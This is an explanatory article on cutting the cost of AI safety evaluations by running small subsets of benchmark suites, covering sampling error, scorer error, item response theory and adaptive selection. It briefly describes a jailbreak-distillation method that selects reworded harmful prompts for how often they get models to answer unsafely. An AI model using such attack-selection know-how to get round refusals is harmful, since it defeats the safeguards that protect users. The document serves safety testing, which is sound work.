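# Small subset benchmarks as fast proxies for full safety evaluation suites

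## Full safety suites, small subsets and the decisions they serve

A safety evaluation tests how a language model behaves when its answers could do harm. An evaluator sends the model a set of prompts or tasks, records what it writes or does, and labels each answer safe or unsafe. If a prompt asks how to forge a doctor's prescription, a refusal counts as safe and working instructions count as unsafe. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that the results drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing. Running every test on every version of a model takes a lot of time and money, so evaluators often run a small selection of the prompts and use a cheap automatic procedure to label the answers.

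An *item* is one test prompt or task and the rule for judging the answer. The *scorer* is the automatic procedure that applies the rule, such as a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge. The *failure rate* is the share of items on which the model's answer is unsafe. The *full suite* is the complete set of safety benchmarks (published collections of items) that a release decision should be based on, and a *subset* is the small selection that an evaluator runs instead. A subset can be fixed, with the same items for all models, or adaptive, with each new item chosen based on the model's earlier answers. *Sign-off* is the decision that a model is safe enough to release or use, while *screening* only decides what to examine further.

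The failure rate is a very common but crude measure. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use a pass-or-fail proportion as their main or only metric. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, so most would count an insult and a usable weapon recipe as equal failures. A failure rate is also only how often a model failed on one list of prompts, not the chance that it will harm someone in use, which depends partly on how often real users send similar prompts.

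### What a full suite contains

A suite mixes several kinds of item because a model can easily do well on one kind alone. For example, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless, so suites also include harmless requests that look harmful, where refusing is a failure. Other items cover jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal), dangerous knowledge, and the behavior of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

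Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) worked with six widely used safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, from SimpleSafetyTest with 100 items to SafetyBench with 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Three of the examples below come from their list, and one comes from the eight benchmarks of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. The agent example is *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks.

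| What the items test | Example | Size | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | HarmBench | 400 items | Helping with the request |
| Adversarial prompts in 314 risk categories | AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 items | Helping with the request |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 items | Refusing |
| Biological knowledge of use for weapons | WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 items | Answering correctly |
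| Conduct of an agent | Risky-Bench | About 1,000 runs per model | Acting unsafely |

Benchmark sizes vary with the version and how the items were cleaned. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list 296 items for HarmBench, while Spagliardi and colleagues list 400, so an evaluator who reports a share of HarmBench has to say which list they used. Scoring methods also differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score AdvBench by searching for fixed strings, Do-Not-Answer with a classifier, and HarmBench with a language model.

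### What a full run costs

Spagliardi and colleagues write in their abstract that a full run of modern suites takes around 100,000 responses, but in their introduction they say "hundreds of thousands". Their own six benchmarks total 19,902 items, so both figures describe a broader suite than the one they studied and are useful only as orders of magnitude. That scale is enough to show why evaluators automate scoring. If a person took one minute to score each answer (an assumed figure), 100,000 answers would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 40-hour weeks.

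Getting a short answer to a single prompt from the tested model is cheap, and 68% of the benchmarks reviewed by Yu and colleagues consist of isolated single exchanges. Agent tasks cost more because each step needs at least one call to the model and a task can run to dozens of steps. *Risky-Bench* estimates that a safety test of about 1,000 runs, each with about 20 turns, costs $50 to $500 per model. The upper figure looks low, because at the listed prices and token counts (100 million tokens in, 50 million out), Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost $1,050 rather than the $500 shown in the table.

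Better cost records exist for capability tests, which measure what an agent can do and not whether it behaves safely. Both kinds of test are run the same way, so these prices are a fair guide. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected costs for three recent models. One pass cost $715 to $935 on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, and up to $2,270 on a related test with images. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports $166 to about $800 for 300 web tasks, depending on the model and the software around it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for the same leaderboard, after later additions, at about $46,000 for 242 complete passes, or roughly $190 per pass.

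Shi and colleagues point out that a development cycle may involve dozens of benchmark runs, because the team tests again after each change. Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next, which is a reason to repeat each test. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face community blog, running every test eight times would raise the $40,000 cost to about $320,000.

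Time and access limit safety testing too, not just money. Outside testers told Axios that they sometimes get days before a release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single access point with capped use, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Under such a cap, even a tester with an ample budget cannot finish a large suite in time.

Building a good subset takes work, though. To choose informative items, or to predict the full score from a few of them, the evaluator usually first needs reference models' answers to every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used up to 192 models on 5,255 items, or as many as a million answers. This work is worthwhile when many later models take the short test. For a one-off evaluation, or a benchmark with few items, Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the full benchmark.

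### Fewer items and a cheaper scorer

Evaluators usually run fewer items, so the model under test has to produce fewer answers, and also use a cheaper scorer to reduce the cost of judging. How much each saves depends on the test. In the coding-agent runs of *WebArena-Pro*, the judge cost less than $4 of the $166 to $689 spent on the whole evaluation, so a cheaper judge would save almost nothing. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce published research. The Hugging Face article puts the agent's run at about $400 per paper and the grading at $66 with a small judge model or about $830 with a larger one, so the choice of judge affects the total cost more than the run does.

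The errors that follow from these economies have different causes, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other. Running fewer items brings in sampling error. Suppose (a constructed example) that an evaluator draws 100 items at random from a very large suite and the model fails 5 of them. The observed failure rate *p* is 0.05. Another draw of 100 would contain other items and might produce 3 failures, or 8. The standard error gives the typical size of this scatter, where *n* is the number of items:

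SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.022

That is about 2.2 percentage points, nearly half the failure rate. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, give the general rule that the error of a random sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many items. At the same failure rate, the error is 1.1 points with 400 items and 0.2 points with 10,000.

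The formula applies only when items are drawn at random. If the evaluator picks items because models disagree on them, the failure rate on the subset may differ greatly from the rate on the full suite, and the computed standard error will not reflect the difference.

A scorer can label an unsafe answer safe (a miss) or a safe answer unsafe (a false alarm). Suppose a model gives 500 unsafe answers and 9,500 safe ones on a suite of 10,000 items, a true failure rate of 5%. If the scorer misses 20% of the unsafe answers (100) and raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones (190), it reports 500 − 100 + 190 = 590 failures, or 5.9%. None of the 0.9-point gap is sampling error, because the evaluator ran every item, and a suite ten times as large with the same mix of answers would show the same gap. The gap can also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting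 as judges favour models similar to themselves.

If an evaluator uses both a small subset and a less careful judge, and the result is off by 2 points, they can't tell from that number alone which one caused the error. The simplest check is to rescore the subset's answers with a more careful judge. Because the answers are the same, any change in the failure rate comes from the judge.

### Four uses of a subset

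How much these errors matter depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends settling an evaluation's purpose first because it shapes every later choice. Subsets have four common purposes, and each needs a different quantity.

Consider three constructed models and a subset that consists mostly of difficult items:

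| | Failure rate, full suite | Failure rate, subset |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% |
| Model B | 4% | 20% |
| Model C | 8% | 40% |

**Ranking models.** A leaderboard, or a developer choosing among candidates, needs models ranked by safety. The subset in the table ranks them in the same order as the full suite, with A safest and C least safe. Every rate on the subset is five times too high, but this doesn't change the ranking.

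Developers test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to see whether the failure rate has changed since the last one. A subset that overstates the failure rate by 3 points at every checkpoint still measures the change correctly, because the error cancels. If the evaluator replaces some items or updates the judge between two checkpoints, the error no longer cancels, and the effect of the new items or judge looks like a change in the model. A subset can also exaggerate a real improvement. If A in the table were a later checkpoint of B, the subset would show an improvement of 10 points where the full suite shows 2.

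**Comparing two interventions.** A team comparing two versions of its safety training, or two sets of standing instructions for the model, needs to estimate the difference in failure rates. Both versions should answer the same items, so that most of the chance variation in item selection affects them equally. Suppose that on 100 random items, version 1 fails 12 and version 2 fails 7, with 5 failures in common. Only the 9 items on which the versions have different results provide information about the difference. Version 1 alone fails 7 of these, and version 2 alone fails 2. The estimated difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.0 points. If each version had answered its own 100 random items, with the same failure counts, the standard error would have been 4.1 points.

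To pass or fail a model, an evaluator needs to know whether its failure rate is below a limit. The idea comes from safety engineering, where standards set target probabilities of dangerous failure, as Yu and colleagues describe. Ranking models isn't enough, since the safest of five may still be over the limit. In the constructed table, with a limit of 5%, A and B pass on the full suite, but all three models fail on the subset. Dividing the subset's rates by five would correct the results for these three, but that ratio might not hold for a fourth model with different weaknesses. If most of its failures are on items that the subset leaves out, it will look safer than it is. Even a random subset leaves considerable uncertainty near the limit. For example, 5 failures in 100 items, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, fit a true rate of 3% about as well as one of 7%.

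The first three uses are usually for screening. The Hugging Face article describes Flash-HELM, a procedure for the general benchmark HELM. Flash-HELM runs low-compute evaluations on all models, then high-compute ones on the top candidates. A mistake in the first stage can often be corrected later, as long as every model that advances is still run on the full suite. If a model is approved on the subset result alone, no further evaluation follows, so a wrong pass puts an unsafe model into use.

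Official guidance does not yet settle how much sign-off may rely on a subset. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards body's call for comments on its draft, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES recommends automated evaluation particularly as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. It leaves open whether less compute-intensive versions of evaluations are good practice, and it does not cover refusal testing, a large part of most safety suites.

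## Choosing the items

Methods for choosing a subset differ mainly in what the evaluator needs before starting. A random draw needs only a list of the items. Other methods use the text of the prompts, and the most elaborate ones use answers from reference models, which have already run the full suite. The *target model* is the new model that will run only the subset.

### Random and stratified draws

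In a random draw, the evaluator uses a random number generator to pick *n* items. Every item has the same chance of selection, so the subset's failure rate matches the full suite's on average, and the standard error formula from the previous section applies. The draw does not depend on how earlier models behaved, so the estimate is still right on average when the target model has an unfamiliar weakness. The evaluator can save the list and give every later model the same items.

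A random draw may by chance contain too many or too few items of one kind. In a constructed example, a suite has 900 direct harmful requests, on which a model fails 2%, and 100 jailbreaks, on which it fails 40%. That makes 18 + 40 = 58 failures in 1,000 items, a true failure rate of 5.8%. A random draw of 100 items contains 10 jailbreaks on average, but 7 or 13 would not be unusual, and each jailbreak drawn in place of a direct request adds 0.38 to the expected number of failures. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by dividing the suite into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of items at random from each, here 90 direct requests and 10 jailbreaks. This lowers the standard error of the estimated failure rate from about 2.3 percentage points to 2.0.

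The evaluator could also draw 50 items from each group, which measures the jailbreaks more precisely. Half the subset would then come from a tenth of the suite, so the plain mean would be badly wrong. With 1 failure among the direct requests and 20 among the jailbreaks, the plain mean would be 21%. Weighting each group by its share of the suite gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points.

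Some benchmarks count every group equally, whatever its size, so a subset with the same number of items from each group needs no weights. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) drew items this way in *tinyBenchmarks*, an early study of shrinking capability benchmarks, with group counts that differed by at most one. This stratified sampling was the simplest strategy they tried. The study led to 100-item versions of well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions.

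### Selecting by the text of the prompts

A suite often contains many prompts with nearly the same request. An evaluator can find them without testing any model on the suite by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two prompts is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

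Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, look for a subset that represents the whole suite well. For a subset *A*, they compute

f(*A*) = Σᵢ max over *j* in *A* of *w*ᵢⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of prompts *i* and *j*, with negative values set to zero. Each prompt in the suite thus contributes its similarity to the closest prompt in the subset. The evaluator starts with an empty subset and keeps adding whichever prompt raises the total most. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible total.

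In a constructed example, three prompts about forging prescriptions have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and a fourth prompt, about phishing, has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. A prescription prompt comes first because it scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. The phishing prompt comes next because it raises the total by 0.9, while a second prescription prompt would raise it by only 0.1.

With tens of thousands of prompts, nearly every prompt is slightly similar to every other, and the first few prompts chosen provide most of the possible gain. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only the strongest similarities for each prompt and set the rest to zero. They also set similarities between different benchmarks to zero, so that a prompt from one benchmark cannot stand in for prompts from another. They embed each prompt together with its reference answer or scoring rule. They describe the method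 as "evaluation-unsupervised" because the selection itself uses no model results, but they did use results from reference models to tune how many similarities to keep.

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent and Distinctive*, remove near-duplicates more directly. They treat each prompt as a point, connect similar prompts with lines, and select the maximum independent set, which is the largest group of prompts with no line between any two. Implementing the published formula literally would defeat this aim, because it connects two prompts when their *distance* is at least the threshold, so the selected prompts would all lie close together.

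Here the evaluator sets the similarity threshold, which determines the size of the subset. On four capability benchmarks of 446 to 1,000 prompts, the average subset ranged from 70 to 593 prompts. The threshold that Kjorvezir and colleagues recommend cut the number of prompts by only 37% to 45%. A greedy solver that took less than a second gave nearly the same agreement with the full rankings as solvers that ran for minutes.

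Removing near-duplicates also changes what the subset measures. If a suite has 50 versions of one harmful request and 5 of another, the first counts ten times as much in the full failure rate, while an independent set might keep one of each. Kjorvezir and colleagues regard this as a correction and think a ranking that differs from the full benchmark's may even be desirable. To reproduce the full suite's failure rate, an evaluator would need to restore the original weights, for example by counting how many discarded prompts each selected prompt represents.

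Both studies used capability benchmarks, and their methods may not carry over to safety. Jailbreaks work through wording, so a plain request and a disguised version of it may have similar embeddings even though a model refuses the first and answers the second. Kjorvezir and colleagues found that agreement with the full ranking was weakest on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and they attribute this to the fact that text similarity predicts model performance less well there.

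### Clustering and disagreement among reference models

With reference models, the evaluator can compare items by how those models answered them. Vivek and colleagues introduced this idea in 2024 as Anchor Points. If each reference model either passes both of two items or fails both, running just one of them on a new model is probably enough. Their original method compares the probabilities that models assign to each possible answer, which developers of closed models usually don't release. For safety benchmarks, Spagliardi and colleagues replaced those probabilities with safe-or-unsafe results.

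In their version, the distance between two items is 1 minus the correlation between the reference models' results on them. Identical patterns have a distance of 0 and unrelated patterns a distance of 1. A clustering algorithm called *k*-medoids then picks *k* representative items so that the total distance from every item to its nearest representative is as small as possible. Each representative gets a weight equal to its share of the suite. Here is a constructed example with six items and four reference models:

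| Items | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Chosen item | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | 3/6 |
| 4, 5 | Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 4 | 2/6 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 1/6 |

If a target model fails item 1 and passes items 4 and 6, its estimated failure rate is 3/6, or 50%, because item 1 also represents items 2 and 3. A plain mean over the three chosen items would give 33%. The estimate assumes that a model that fails item 1 also fails items 2 and 3, which may not hold for a target model with different training.

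A larger subset made this way may not contain a smaller one, because the algorithm chooses all the representatives together. An evaluator who expands a subset from 50 items to 100 may have to replace many of the first 50.

Maia Polo and colleagues also clustered capability items by reference models' results, but they warn that the patterns may be coincidental or change over time. As an alternative, they used item response theory to estimate a few properties of each item and clustered the items by those properties. This requires enough reference models to estimate the properties well. Yao and colleagues repeated a similar estimate on different groups of their 18 models and compared the resulting item similarities. The rank correlation between the repeats ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another, so on some benchmarks the clusters would depend heavily on which models were available.

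DISCO, which Rubinstein and colleagues published in 2026, selects items on which models give diverse answers. It too was designed for answer probabilities, and Spagliardi and colleagues again made a version for safe-or-unsafe results. They rank items by entropy:

H = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of reference models that answer safely. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 when half the models pass an item, 0.33 when 90% do and 0.06 when 99% do. The subset is simply the *k* items with the highest values.

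Ranking items by entropy needs almost no computation, but entropy doesn't depend on *which* models fail. If half the models fail an item because it is ambiguous or because the judge labels the answers erratically, the item gets the highest possible entropy but gives no information about which models are safer. The top-ranked items may also be near-duplicates, since the method scores each item on its own.

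### Item response theory

Item response theory, or IRT, comes from human testing and addresses the problem of which models fail. It assumes that each model has an ability θ, here its tendency to answer safely, and estimates two properties of each item. In the two-parameter version, which both 2026 IRT studies of safety benchmarks use, the probability of a safe answer is

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

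The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering safely. The discrimination *a* determines how quickly the chance of a safe answer rises with ability. An item has a large *a* if safer models pass it and less safe models fail it, and an *a* near zero if failing it has little to do with a model's general safety.

The Fisher information of an item measures how much an answer to it narrows down a model's ability:

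I = *a*²P(1 − P)

Information is highest when the outcome is most uncertain, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. Two constructed items show the effect:

| | Model at θ = *b* | Model at θ = *b* + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp item, *a* = 2 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Dull item, *a* = 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.04 |

When the items' difficulty matches a model's ability, one sharp item gives as much information as sixteen dull ones. A much safer model passes the sharp item 99.8% of the time, so the item gives almost no information about that model. The dull item is then nearly four times as informative, although neither helps much. No item is informative for every model, so a subset chosen for today's models may do little to distinguish much safer ones.

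The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1/√(total information). Using 25 sharp items at exactly the right difficulty would give a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2.

To obtain *a* and *b*, the evaluator builds a table with a row for each reference model and a column for each item, then fits all the abilities and item properties together. Each result must be safe or unsafe, so when a benchmark used several grades, Spagliardi and colleagues counted only the judge's highest safety category as safe. Fitting the models and choosing the subsets took one to two hours on ordinary processors. Published results supplied the reference models' answers for four of the six benchmarks, and running 29 models on the other two, both multiple-choice, cost about $100.

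The number of reference models is more often the limit. Human tests may have thousands of test-takers, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models. If an item divides a small group of models perfectly, the best-fitting *a* is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prevented this by adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

They tested the effect by splitting the models into two halves, fitting each half separately, and comparing the estimates for the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without the priors, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With the priors, they kept 68% and 76%. This check is useful before choosing items by discrimination, because much of an item's estimated discrimination may come from the particular models in the group.

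### Building a fixed subset

An evaluator with a fitted IRT model could add up each item's information over all the reference models and take the items with the highest totals. Spagliardi and colleagues call this Total Fisher Information. Its drawback is that the top items may all be informative about the same models. Consider three constructed items and two reference models:

| Item | *a* | *b* | Information about model with θ = 0 | Information about model with θ = 3 | Total |
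|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

A and B have the two highest totals. Together they give a standard error of 0.7 for the first model but 7.1 for the second, safer model, which is too large to be useful.

Their greedy alternative, Marginal Fisher Information, takes account of the items already in the subset:

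1. Estimate the ability of every reference model from its answers to all items.
2. For each item not yet in the subset, work out what every model's standard error would be if that item were added.
3. Add the item that makes the sum of these standard errors smallest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset has *k* items.

In the example, greedy selection picks C first. C alone leaves standard errors of 6.4 and 1.3, which sum to 7.7, while A or B alone would leave a sum of 11.1. Adding A next reduces the errors to 1.0 and 1.3. The resulting subset measures both models acceptably well, and it includes the item that ranked last by total information.

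A third variant sorts the items into four groups from easiest to hardest and picks from each in turn, using the same standard-error rule within each group. This guarantees that the subset includes some of the hardest items, on which the safest models differ.

A single ability may not describe a model's performance across a whole suite. Frequent refusals raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others, so a single "safety" scale would give some items misleading discrimination values. Both studies fit each benchmark separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then grouped the benchmarks into three broader abilities and built a 25-item test for each.

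### Adaptive selection

Adaptive tests are familiar from computer-based exams for students. Hofmann and colleagues introduced a version for capability benchmarks in 2025 under the name Fluid Benchmarking, which Spagliardi and colleagues then applied to safety. It requires a fitted IRT model and proceeds as follows:

1. Set the estimated ability to 0, the average of the assumed distribution.
2. Compute the information of every unused item at the current estimate and select the item with the most.
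3. Send that item to the target model and have the scorer label the answer.
4. Update the estimate from all the answers so far.
5. Return to step 2 until the model has answered the planned number of items.

The estimate in step 4 is the most probable ability given the answers and a standard normal prior. Early in the test, the prior keeps one or two answers from pushing the estimate to an extreme. In this constructed run, the available items all have *a* = 2 and their difficulties are spaced 0.5 apart:

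| Item | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | Safe | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Safe | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.0 | Unsafe | 0.64 | 0.53 |

After each safe answer, the test moves to a harder item. An unsafe answer lowers the estimate of the model's safety, but the standard error still shrinks because the result was uncertain in advance.

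Adaptive selection avoids items that are far too easy or too hard for the target model, which a fixed subset used for many models cannot always do. However, the evaluator can't send all the items at once, since each choice depends on the previous label. A scoring error also affects more than one result, because it changes which items come next.

Two models may answer almost entirely different items, so their raw failure rates are not comparable. The fitted IRT model puts both on the same ability scale, but the comparison then depends on how accurate the IRT model is. An evaluator comparing two versions of the same model also loses the benefit of having both answer identical items.

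### Choosing prompts that make models fail

Some evaluators want a subset that exposes as many weaknesses as possible. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, start with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and use existing automated attacks to produce many reworded versions of each. They try these on four small open "development models" and choose prompts according to how many of the four give an unsafe answer. The chosen prompts become a fixed benchmark for other models, so the evaluator runs the computationally intensive attacks only once, rather than for every target model.

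The simplest rule selects the prompts that defeat the most development models. This can leave some of the original requests without a prompt, so a second rule goes through the requests in turn and selects the most successful prompt for each. A combined rule selects one prompt per request, then fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts overall.

These rules nearly reverse the logic of DISCO and IRT. The first rule ranks a prompt highest if it defeats all four development models, even though those models don't differ on it. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues saw the effect on single-turn prompts. Compared with a random choice from the same pool, the first rule raised the average attack success rate on other models from 53.1% to 81.8%, but clearly separated fewer pairs of models. The 81.8% rate also doesn't estimate how often models fail on the whole pool, because the evaluator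 chose the prompts for their success. Such a subset is suited to finding weaknesses and to checking whether a new safeguard stops attacks that used to work.

### Dropping items on which models agree

Both IRT studies of safety benchmarks discard some items before choosing any. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove every item on which all models got the same result, as well as items that had no valid answers. These total 188 items, less than 4% of their suite. Spagliardi and colleagues remove items with a variance *p*(1 − *p*) of 0.01 or less, where *p* is again the share of models that answer safely.

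The second rule gets stricter as the number of models grows. Spagliardi and colleagues had at most 82. If one model out of 82 fails an item, the variance is 0.012 and the item stays, so the rule drops only items on which all the models agree. With 100 models, a single failure gives a variance of 0.0099, and the rule would drop the item. An evaluator who adds reference models without changing the threshold therefore discards more items that only a few models fail.

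When the goal is to rank models, it is sensible to drop items on which all models get the same result. In a constructed example, all models pass 400 of 1,000 items, and models X and Y fail 30 and 60 of the other 600. Their failure rates are 3% and 6% on the full suite, and 5% and 10% without the 400 items. Y fails twice as often as X in both cases, and the evaluator needs 400 fewer answers per model.

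Items on which every model scores the same also cause technical problems. The correlation that Anchor Points uses is undefined for them. In IRT, an item that every model passes has no finite best-fitting difficulty, because lowering the difficulty estimate always improves the fit slightly.

The initial filter keeps an item that 81 of 82 models pass, but selection by information rarely puts it in a small subset, because it is usually far too easy for most of the models to give much information. Leaving out easy items is risky for a release decision, because the next model may fail an item that every past model passed.

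### Estimating the full score

After the target model answers the subset, the evaluator still has to estimate the model's failure rate on the full suite. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice of estimator as separate from the selection of items, and in their tests on capability benchmarks the estimator usually mattered more when the target and reference models were similar. Some estimators work only with certain kinds of subset.

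The plain mean, which is the failure rate on the subset, estimates the full suite's failure rate when items are drawn at random or by stratified sampling that keeps the suite's proportions. With unequal strata or clusters, a weighted mean replaces it. When items are chosen by difficulty, disagreement or information, neither mean estimates the full failure rate.

Regression on reference models can correct for such a choice. The evaluator fits a formula that predicts each reference model's failure rate on the full suite from its results on the subset. For models A, B and C in the previous section, the formula would multiply the subset result by 0.2. Zhang and colleagues give each item its own weight and use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, a formula with 50 weights could fit 50 reference models perfectly and still predict badly for the next one. Fonseca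 Rivera and colleagues use a spline, a flexible curve, with the short-test score and the estimated ability as inputs. Both methods assume that the relationship seen in the reference models also holds for the target.

An IRT model offers another route, which Maia Polo and colleagues call p-IRT. The evaluator uses the actual results for the items in the subset and the model's predicted probabilities for all the others, and averages the whole set. If the IRT model is wrong about the unseen items, however, answering more items does not remove the error quickly, because most of the average still consists of predictions. Their second estimator, gp-IRT, therefore mixes p-IRT with the weighted mean of the subset. The weighted mean gets the share

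λ = *B*²/(*s*²/*n* + *B*²)

where *B* is the estimated bias of the IRT prediction, *s*² is the average variance of the results and *n* is the number of items answered. With a bias of 2 percentage points and a variance of 0.05 (constructed values), λ is 0.44 for 100 items and 0.76 for 400. The more items the target model answers, the more the estimate depends on its own results.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) also predicts the unseen items, but it uses the seen ones to correct the prediction. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from other areas of statistics. For a suite of *N* items, of which the target model has answered *n* randomly drawn ones, the estimate is

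estimate = *y* + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × (*m*ᵤ − *m*ₛ)

Here *y* is the observed failure rate on the seen items, and *m*ₛ and *m*ᵤ are the average predicted failure rates on the seen and unseen items. The evaluator adjusts the observed rate for how much harder or easier the unseen items appear to be.

For a constructed example, suppose that the previous checkpoint has run a full suite of 1,000 items, and the evaluator uses its results as the prediction for a new checkpoint. On 100 random items, the old checkpoint fails 6 and the new one fails 8. On the other 900, the old checkpoint failed 90, or 10%. The estimate for the new checkpoint is

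8% + 0.9 × (10% − 6%) = 11.6%

Predicting first and correcting afterwards gives the same result. The 8 observed failures and 90 predicted ones make 98 out of 1,000, or 9.8%. The prediction was 2 points too low on the seen items, so the evaluator adds 2 points for the unseen 90% of items. This raises the estimate by 1.8 points, to 11.6%.

Zhang and colleagues fit a separate ridge regression for each target model, using the seen items, to predict the target's result on an item from the reference models' results on the same item. Fitting this regression and computing the correction on the same items tends to make the prediction look better than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting on one half of the seen items, computing the correction on the other half, and then swapping the halves.

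Because of the correction, the estimate approaches the true rate as *n* grows even if the predictions are poor. The quality of the predictions affects only the estimate's precision. If predicted and actual results have a correlation of 0.5 and the subset is a small part of the suite, AIPW can reduce the variance by up to about a quarter, which is equivalent to testing about a third more items. If they are uncorrelated, AIPW is no more precise than the plain mean. The formula requires a random draw, so an evaluator can't use it to fix a subset of hand-picked or high-information items.

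### Matching the method to the evaluation

| Method | Needed in advance | Same items for all models | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified draw | List of items, and groups if stratified | Yes, if drawn once | Estimating a failure rate, including that of an unusual model |
| Text similarity | Prompts and an embedding model | Yes | A new suite that few models have run |
| Clustering | Reference models' answers | Yes | Estimating scores of models similar to the reference models |
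| Disagreement | Reference models' answers | Yes | A quick ranking with little computation |
| IRT, fixed subset | Answers from many reference models | Yes | Ranking many models or checkpoints |
| IRT, adaptive | Answers from many reference models, and immediate scoring | No | Ranking when each answer is expensive |
| Success against development models | A pool of attack prompts and a few models to try them on | Yes | Looking for weaknesses |

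Careful selection helps less as the subset grows. With 10 or 20 items, a random draw may easily miss the few informative ones, and an adaptive test or a greedy IRT subset has a clear advantage on many benchmarks. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, random draws of 50 items estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run several hundred items will often do better to draw them at random and put the remaining effort into a good estimator.

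How much selection helps also depends on the benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of the discrimination values with their average. Selection should help if a few items discriminate much better than the rest, but less so if all items are about equal. They call this a rule of thumb because it failed on two of their six benchmarks.

Neither study establishes a minimum number of reference models for IRT. Yao and colleagues got unstable results with 18 models across 35 capability benchmarks, while Spagliardi and colleagues used 29 models for their two multiple-choice benchmarks and 77 or more for the others. An evaluator with a dozen models can still draw a stratified sample, and can try AIPW with the reference model most similar to the target as the predictor.

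The need to compare results can outweigh both considerations. A developer following one model through training should normally give every checkpoint the same items, even if an adaptive test would measure each checkpoint slightly better. If two checkpoints score differently, the developer can then see which answers changed.

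## Testing the subset on models it was not built from

A subset chosen to reproduce the full-suite results of a set of reference models will match those results well, but part of the match may be luck. A suite of 1,000 items has so many possible subsets of 50 that some will closely match the full results of 40 models by chance. The subset is useful only if it also works for models that were not used to choose it. An evaluator can check this without waiting for a new model by choosing the items with only some of the reference models and testing the subset on the rest.

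### The held-out test

The test reuses the answers that the reference models have already given.

1. Divide the reference models at random into a building group and a test group.
2. Choose the items, and fit any formula or IRT model, using the building group alone.
3. For each model in the test group, take its results on the chosen items and estimate its result on the full suite.
4. Compare the estimates with the actual full results, either as an average error in percentage points or as ρ, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual order of the models.
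5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random subsets of the same size.
6. Return to step 1 with a new division, and average over many divisions.

Here is a constructed result for a test group of four models:

| | Actual failure rate | Estimate from chosen subset | Estimate from random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Model 3 | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| Model 4 | 14% | 13% | 10% |

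The chosen subset is off by 1.25 points on average and puts the models in the right order (ρ = 1). The random subset is off by 2.75 points and swaps two pairs (ρ = 0.6).

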